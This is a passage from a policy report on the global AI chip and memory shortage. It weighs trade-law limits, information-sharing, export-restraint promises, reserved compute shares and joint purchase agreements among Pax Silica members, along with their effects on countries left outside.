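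CNAS sees a more modest use for Pax Silica. Governments that subsidise chip plants separately may all spend on the same bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs. The trade association SEMI, which represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, gives some support to this worry. In *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter to four American cabinet secretaries, SEMI warns that the rush to make memory is straining supplies of specialty chemicals and high-purity gases. Pax Silica could divide these investments among its members while each keeps the right to restrict exports.

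Some members are also preparing to rely on each other less. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration shortly after the Commission adopted a package that included a second Chips Act. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents membership as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. A June 2026 document from the Council of the EU cites the Nexperia dispute as evidence that dependence on outside suppliers leaves whole markets exposed.

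### Selling American technology and aligning controls

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, helps foreign buyers pay for AI. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The order does not set aside chips for any country. CNAS points out that the programme can work only if American companies have enough chips to sell.

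The declaration had 25 signatories by August. Thirty-five governments endorsed a related statement at the June summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that they agreed to explore exporting AI systems jointly and to widen access to compute. Signing may make it easier for a government to finance a purchase, but it gives that government no stronger claim to a delivery date.

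Allies have coordinated more closely on keeping chips from China. Export controls on goods with military uses are usually coordinated through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states decide by consensus. Russia is a member and can block new controls, so Washington has negotiated separately with Japan and the Netherlands. In September 2024 BIS also offered to let countries receive certain quantum and chipmaking technologies from the United States without a licence if they adopted equivalent controls on them. Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, this offer requires each side to give something up in exchange for what it gets.

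Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a shared structure for export controls, because buyers exploit the gaps between national rules. It also argues that Washington's policy shifts make it hard for Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands to plan, and give other friendly states reason not to depend on AI systems they do not control.

### Sharing machines instead of chips

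Some governments share computing time so that researchers can use chips they don't own. Two such schemes are operating, both for rich countries, while two more for poorer countries are still proposals.

| Scheme | Who it serves | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Researchers and teachers in the United States | $30 million for fiscal 2026, plus company contributions | Pilot since January 2024 |
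| LUMI supercomputer, Finland | European researchers and companies | About €200 million, half from the EU | Running |
| Global Fund on AI, UN Secretary-General's proposal | Developing countries | Target of $3 billion | Proposed |
| Africa AI Fund | African countries | Target of $60 billion | Announced in April 2025 |

NAIRR's $30 million, if spent entirely on computing, would rent about 1,250 Nvidia H100s for a year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. CNAS wants Congress to increase the budget substantially because rising prices could drive academic researchers out of the field.

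The LUMI supercomputer is the best working model of sharing between states. It belongs to the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers together. Half of its computing time goes to users chosen at European level, and the rest is divided among a group of countries in proportion to what each paid. Researchers in Estonia and Iceland therefore get part of a machine that neither country could keep busy alone. A shared machine is less likely to sit idle, since one country can use time that another doesn't need.

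The UN fund would cover skills and data as well as computing. If it met its $3 billion target and spent everything on computing, it could rent about 125,000 H100s for a year. That would help universities that have none a great deal, but $3 billion is less than half a percent of what the five largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

### What trade law allows

The WTO's rules against export bans, and the temporary exception for critical shortages, apply to chips as well as wheat. Article XXI of GATT has a much wider exemption, which lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when trade supplies a military or during an "emergency in international relations".

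Governments have used this exception for export controls almost since the agreement began. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for strategic goods. Members rejected the complaint 17 to 1.

WTO panels have more recently set some limits. In 2019 a panel ruled for Russia in a dispute over its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel held that judges can decide whether an emergency exists, but that a state has wide freedom to define its own security interests if it acts in good faith. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that excess global steel production amounted to such an emergency. The United States appealed, and the ruling has no effect because the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the appeal.

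China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security, and three years later the complaint had not reached a panel.

In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japan cited security, while South Korea saw retaliation for court rulings about wartime forced labour. South Korea complained to the WTO, but the two American allies settled the dispute themselves in March 2023, when Japan lifted the measures and South Korea withdrew its complaint. Both later signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which would not stop either from imposing similar controls.

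Under these precedents, the United States has a strong defence for its limits on accelerator exports to China. A general rule that sellers serve home buyers first seems harder to defend, because a shortage of chips for commercial data centres looks more like the steel case than a war. WTO members normally have to treat one another equally, so a club that lifted export limits only among its own members would need the security exception or a free-trade agreement to justify the difference.

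### Publishing output, orders and stocks

A chip version of AMIS, the information system for grain markets, would publish how many advanced wafers and HBM stacks factories make, how many orders they hold and how many accelerators are in storage. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to require TSMC and the memory makers to report. Buyers, including defence ministries and Chinese cloud companies, would have to supply the figures on stored accelerators.

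The United States tried a smaller version in September 2021, when the Commerce Department asked companies for data on chip supplies and more than 150 replied. The department found that buyers' typical stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, which helped show that the shortage was real. But TSMC would not hand over information about individual customers.

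The World Semiconductor Council already brings together the chip industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and their governments meet alongside it each year. Unlike Pax Silica, it includes China. In a joint statement, the World Semiconductor Council (2026) reported that associations had highlighted the need for better data to guide officials and business leaders.

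The governments' record of sharing information is discouraging, however. They reviewed 42 subsidy programmes in two rounds and began on another 12 in 2023. By June 2026 they had not said they would hold the usual workshop on subsidies that year, and they disagreed about which programmes to include. Order books are far more sensitive than subsidies, many of which are already public.

Checking figures on chips would be easier than checking figures on grain, which millions of farmers and households store. Auditors could compare the shipments reported by a few suppliers with the deliveries reported by their customers. A buyer might still hide chips in a subsidiary or report crated accelerators as installed, though low electricity use could expose the false report, since running accelerators draw a lot of power. Governments would probably leave out military purchases.

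Companies would object that publishing output could reveal their plans to competitors. It could also help memory makers restrict supply together, which the American class action already accuses them of doing. The World Semiconductor Council has antitrust lawyers present throughout its meetings for this reason. Publishing only national totals, a few months late, would reduce both dangers, but old figures are less useful in a panic.

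Good figures would help most with duplicate orders, because manufacturers could then see how much of the demand was real, but they would not necessarily calm buyers. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and supply to fall short until at least late 2028. Official confirmation of such a forecast would give every buyer a reason to order early. AMIS had the same difficulty in 2022, when it could not reassure buyers that stocks were ample.

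### A promise to keep selling

Chip-producing states could promise not to restrict sales to any country that poses no security concern, even during a shortage. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to agree, and the promise would need to cover memory, chipmaking machines and materials as well as finished accelerators. Singapore and New Zealand made a similar but smaller promise in April 2020 to keep trade open in a list of medical and other essential goods.

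A government that broke the promise by holding back its own product would risk losing parts its companies need. Wheat exporters do not face this risk because they do not need each other's wheat, but Nvidia cannot make accelerators without South Korean memory, and South Korean plants cannot run without American and Dutch machines. Retaliation would hurt everyone, as the Nexperia dispute showed, so each government has good reason to keep the promise as long as it expects the others to do so.

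The definition of a security concern is the weak point. A government that wanted to favour home buyers could claim that chips sent to a competitor might end up in China, and this would often be hard to disprove because the risk is real. It could also approve licences so slowly that foreign buyers lost their place in the queue. An agreement could limit both tactics by requiring governments to name the countries of concern in advance, publish how long licences take and treat an application as approved if officials miss a deadline. A committee of members could review late additions to the list, but the US government is unlikely to let foreign officials overrule its judgement about smuggling.

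Governments can also put their own buyers first without restricting exports. In 2021 the United States used the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill American vaccine makers' orders first, and manufacturers in India complained that they could not get materials. Under the EU's 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can require certain plants to prioritise essential orders if the Council declares a chip crisis. A promise not to ban exports would leave these powers in place, and defence and health ministries would resist extending it to cover them.

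Domestic buyers would resist too. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, Senator Moreno wants the Trump administration to press Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung to put American demand for memory first, especially the car industry's. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so Washington would be asking an ally's companies for the kind of preference that the promise would rule out.

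### A share for research and poorer states

Another design would reserve part of each year's supply for public research and for countries with little compute. The World Food Programme's exemption from grain export bans protects only purchases that the agency can pay for. A reserved share of chips would need the same exemption from export bans, and it would also need funding because the intended users can't pay current prices.

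Medicine has a closer precedent. Under a 2011 World Health Organization agreement, flu vaccine makers sign contracts promising the organisation about a tenth of their output in a future pandemic, partly donated and partly sold at affordable prices. In return, they get access to virus samples. They commit before the emergency, when they give up little by doing so. No flu pandemic has tested the agreement yet. COVAX, a joint scheme to buy Covid vaccines for rich and poor countries, had to compete for doses after the shortage began. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about half of that by early 2022, partly because India, its main early supplier, stopped exports for several months.

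Computing time for AI would be easier to share than hardware, because a country without spare electricity could not run the hardware. Cloud companies could reserve hours on machines they already operate. The companies, the American government and whoever pays would all have to agree.

Reserving a small share would cost other customers little. Reserving 1 percent of world supply for users who would otherwise have bought none would raise the price for everyone else by about 2 percent, at the demand elasticity of −0.5 used in the earlier examples. Reserving 10 percent, the share the vaccine makers promised, would raise it by about 20 percent.

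An auditor could check usage records to see whether the hours were delivered and who used them. Companies might offer their oldest machines, or hours when few researchers wanted them, so the agreement would have to specify performance and availability. Governments receiving the hours could hand them to favoured companies or resell them abroad. Publishing the list of users would expose some of this, though it would not help a researcher whose own government controlled the applications. The machines would also remain under foreign jurisdiction, which many states buy sovereign compute to avoid.

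AI companies that are already short of compute would object to giving any up, and other groups would ask for shares of their own. CSIS reports that American consumer-electronics groups have urged the government to make sure existing memory capacity reaches companies like theirs. Phone makers can point to their millions of customers, and hospitals can point to medical devices. Officials who allocate chips would have to choose among such claims, and every group has an incentive to exaggerate its needs.

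### Buying together to build factories

Governments could also commit in advance to buying part of a new factory's output for several years. They would then take on some of the risk of a glut, which makes memory makers hesitate to build. This is the only one of the four designs meant to increase the supply of chips rather than calm buyers or divide up the existing supply.

Suppose a new memory plant expects annual sales of $10 billion, and a group of governments agrees to buy a fifth of its output for $2 billion a year. If the market price later falls by 60 percent, that memory will be worth $0.8 billion, and the governments will lose $1.2 billion a year. They would be paying for the extra factory, much as they pay storage costs for a grain reserve. Governments could reduce the cost by guaranteeing only a minimum price and leaving the company to find buyers.

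A joint plan commits the United States and the EU to explore similar tools for minerals, namely price floors and advance purchase agreements, according to SEMI's *European Policy Brief April 2026* (2026). The US Trade Representative wants the plan to lead to a binding agreement among several countries. For chips, the EU's 2023 law already allows the Commission to buy on behalf of member states in a declared crisis, though by then it is too late to build anything.

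The participating governments, their finance ministries and at least one manufacturer would have to agree. Courts or arbitrators could enforce the contract, which makes cheating harder than under a diplomatic promise. A government might still withdraw when prices fell, as the Philippines did when it suspended rice imports in 2025, and a manufacturer might delay deliveries when it could sell for more elsewhere. Deposits would discourage withdrawal, and penalties would discourage late delivery. Neither would stop other countries from enjoying the lower prices without contributing, a problem that helped to defeat the world grain reserve in the 1970s.

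New memory plants also take years to open. In August 2026 SK Hynix committed about $38 billion to two South Korean plants, whose first clean rooms will open in December 2028 and June 2029, according to StorageReview's *Micron and SK hynix Commit Billions to Memory Capacity*. If governments financed a plant today, it would open even later. If Team Group's forecast is right, the shortage could be over by then, and the new memory would add to a glut. Joint purchases make more sense as protection against the next shortage than as relief from this one, so they are hard to justify to voters who want cheaper laptops now.

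### The industry's case for private contracts

Chip companies argue that they are already solving the problem. SEMI forecasts in its letter that spending on equipment for advanced memory plants will reach $52 billion in 2026, up 29 percent, and $57 billion in 2027. Long-term agreements let manufacturers know how much to build and give customers a dependable supply. SEMI warns the American government against interfering with prices or capacity. CSIS reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have made the same argument and opposed letting more Chinese memory into the American market.

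The industry is right that supply does not increase when officials redirect memory from data centres to phone makers. A price cap would also weaken the incentive to add capacity. Contracts that oblige customers to pay make duplicate orders expensive, so they should help manufacturers judge demand more accurately than the cancellable orders of 2020–22 did.

But private contracts also determine who goes without. In July 2026 the South Korean government announced semiconductor deals worth $950 billion between Korean and foreign companies, including five-year memory partnerships between SK Group and Nvidia, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026). Buyers of that size can commit years ahead, but a university or a small country's ministry usually can't, and CSIS expects such buyers to face higher prices and less access to compute. SEMI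 itself mentions that manufacturers are making allocations to critical sectors, so companies are already rationing by their own criteria.

The manufacturers' advice also suits their interests, since high prices have brought them record sales. They still want some government help, and SEMI asks for a longer and broader tax credit for chip plants and for faster permits. Those measures could increase supply without officials choosing the buyers, but they would not help customers who cannot get a contract. The industry's argument is therefore much stronger against price controls and compulsory allocation than against joint purchases, which could get small buyers the same kind of contract that large ones already have.

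### Countries outside the club

An agreement among a few allies is easier to reach than a universal one, but it can move the shortage to everyone else. The harm depends on what the members promise. Outsiders can still compete for the same chips if members only agree not to restrict exports to each other, but they get only what is left if members guarantee to meet each other's needs in full.

Such a guarantee works like one country serving its home buyers first, but on a larger scale. If world supply falls 5 percent short and the club's members account for 80 percent of demand, outsiders lose a quarter of the chips they want. If the club grows to 90 percent of demand, the remaining outsiders lose half. Each new member makes the shortage worse for those still outside, and if every country joined, nobody could keep the guarantee. A universal agreement would have to settle how its members share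 a shortage, a question a club can avoid by shifting the shortage to outsiders.

Frightened outsiders would then bid against one another. If 80 percent of demand is inside the club and elasticity is again −0.5, the price outside has to rise by 50 percent. If those outsiders try to buy a fifth more as insurance, the price has to rise by 75 percent, and they still receive no more chips. Club members would see little of this panic and might conclude that their agreement had worked.

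Pax Silica has not guaranteed its members' supply, so it cannot yet have this effect. Some observers already fear it, and Carnegie Endowment notes that they have described the group as a club whose insiders could control the choke points of the chip supply chain. Bean reports that critics also complain that it excludes Canada and Mexico. More than 100 other countries are also outside it. Bean, who supports the initiative, warns that countries may turn to other suppliers if they see no clear benefit. China would welcome some of them, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with particular attention to developing countries. But its chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home.

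A club could lower these risks by publishing the terms on which any country may join and by promising not to tighten restrictions on outsiders to supply its members. It could also reserve a share of computing time for countries that remain outside. Its members would then have to give up some of the priority that made joining attractive, which they would be most reluctant to do when chips were scarcest.
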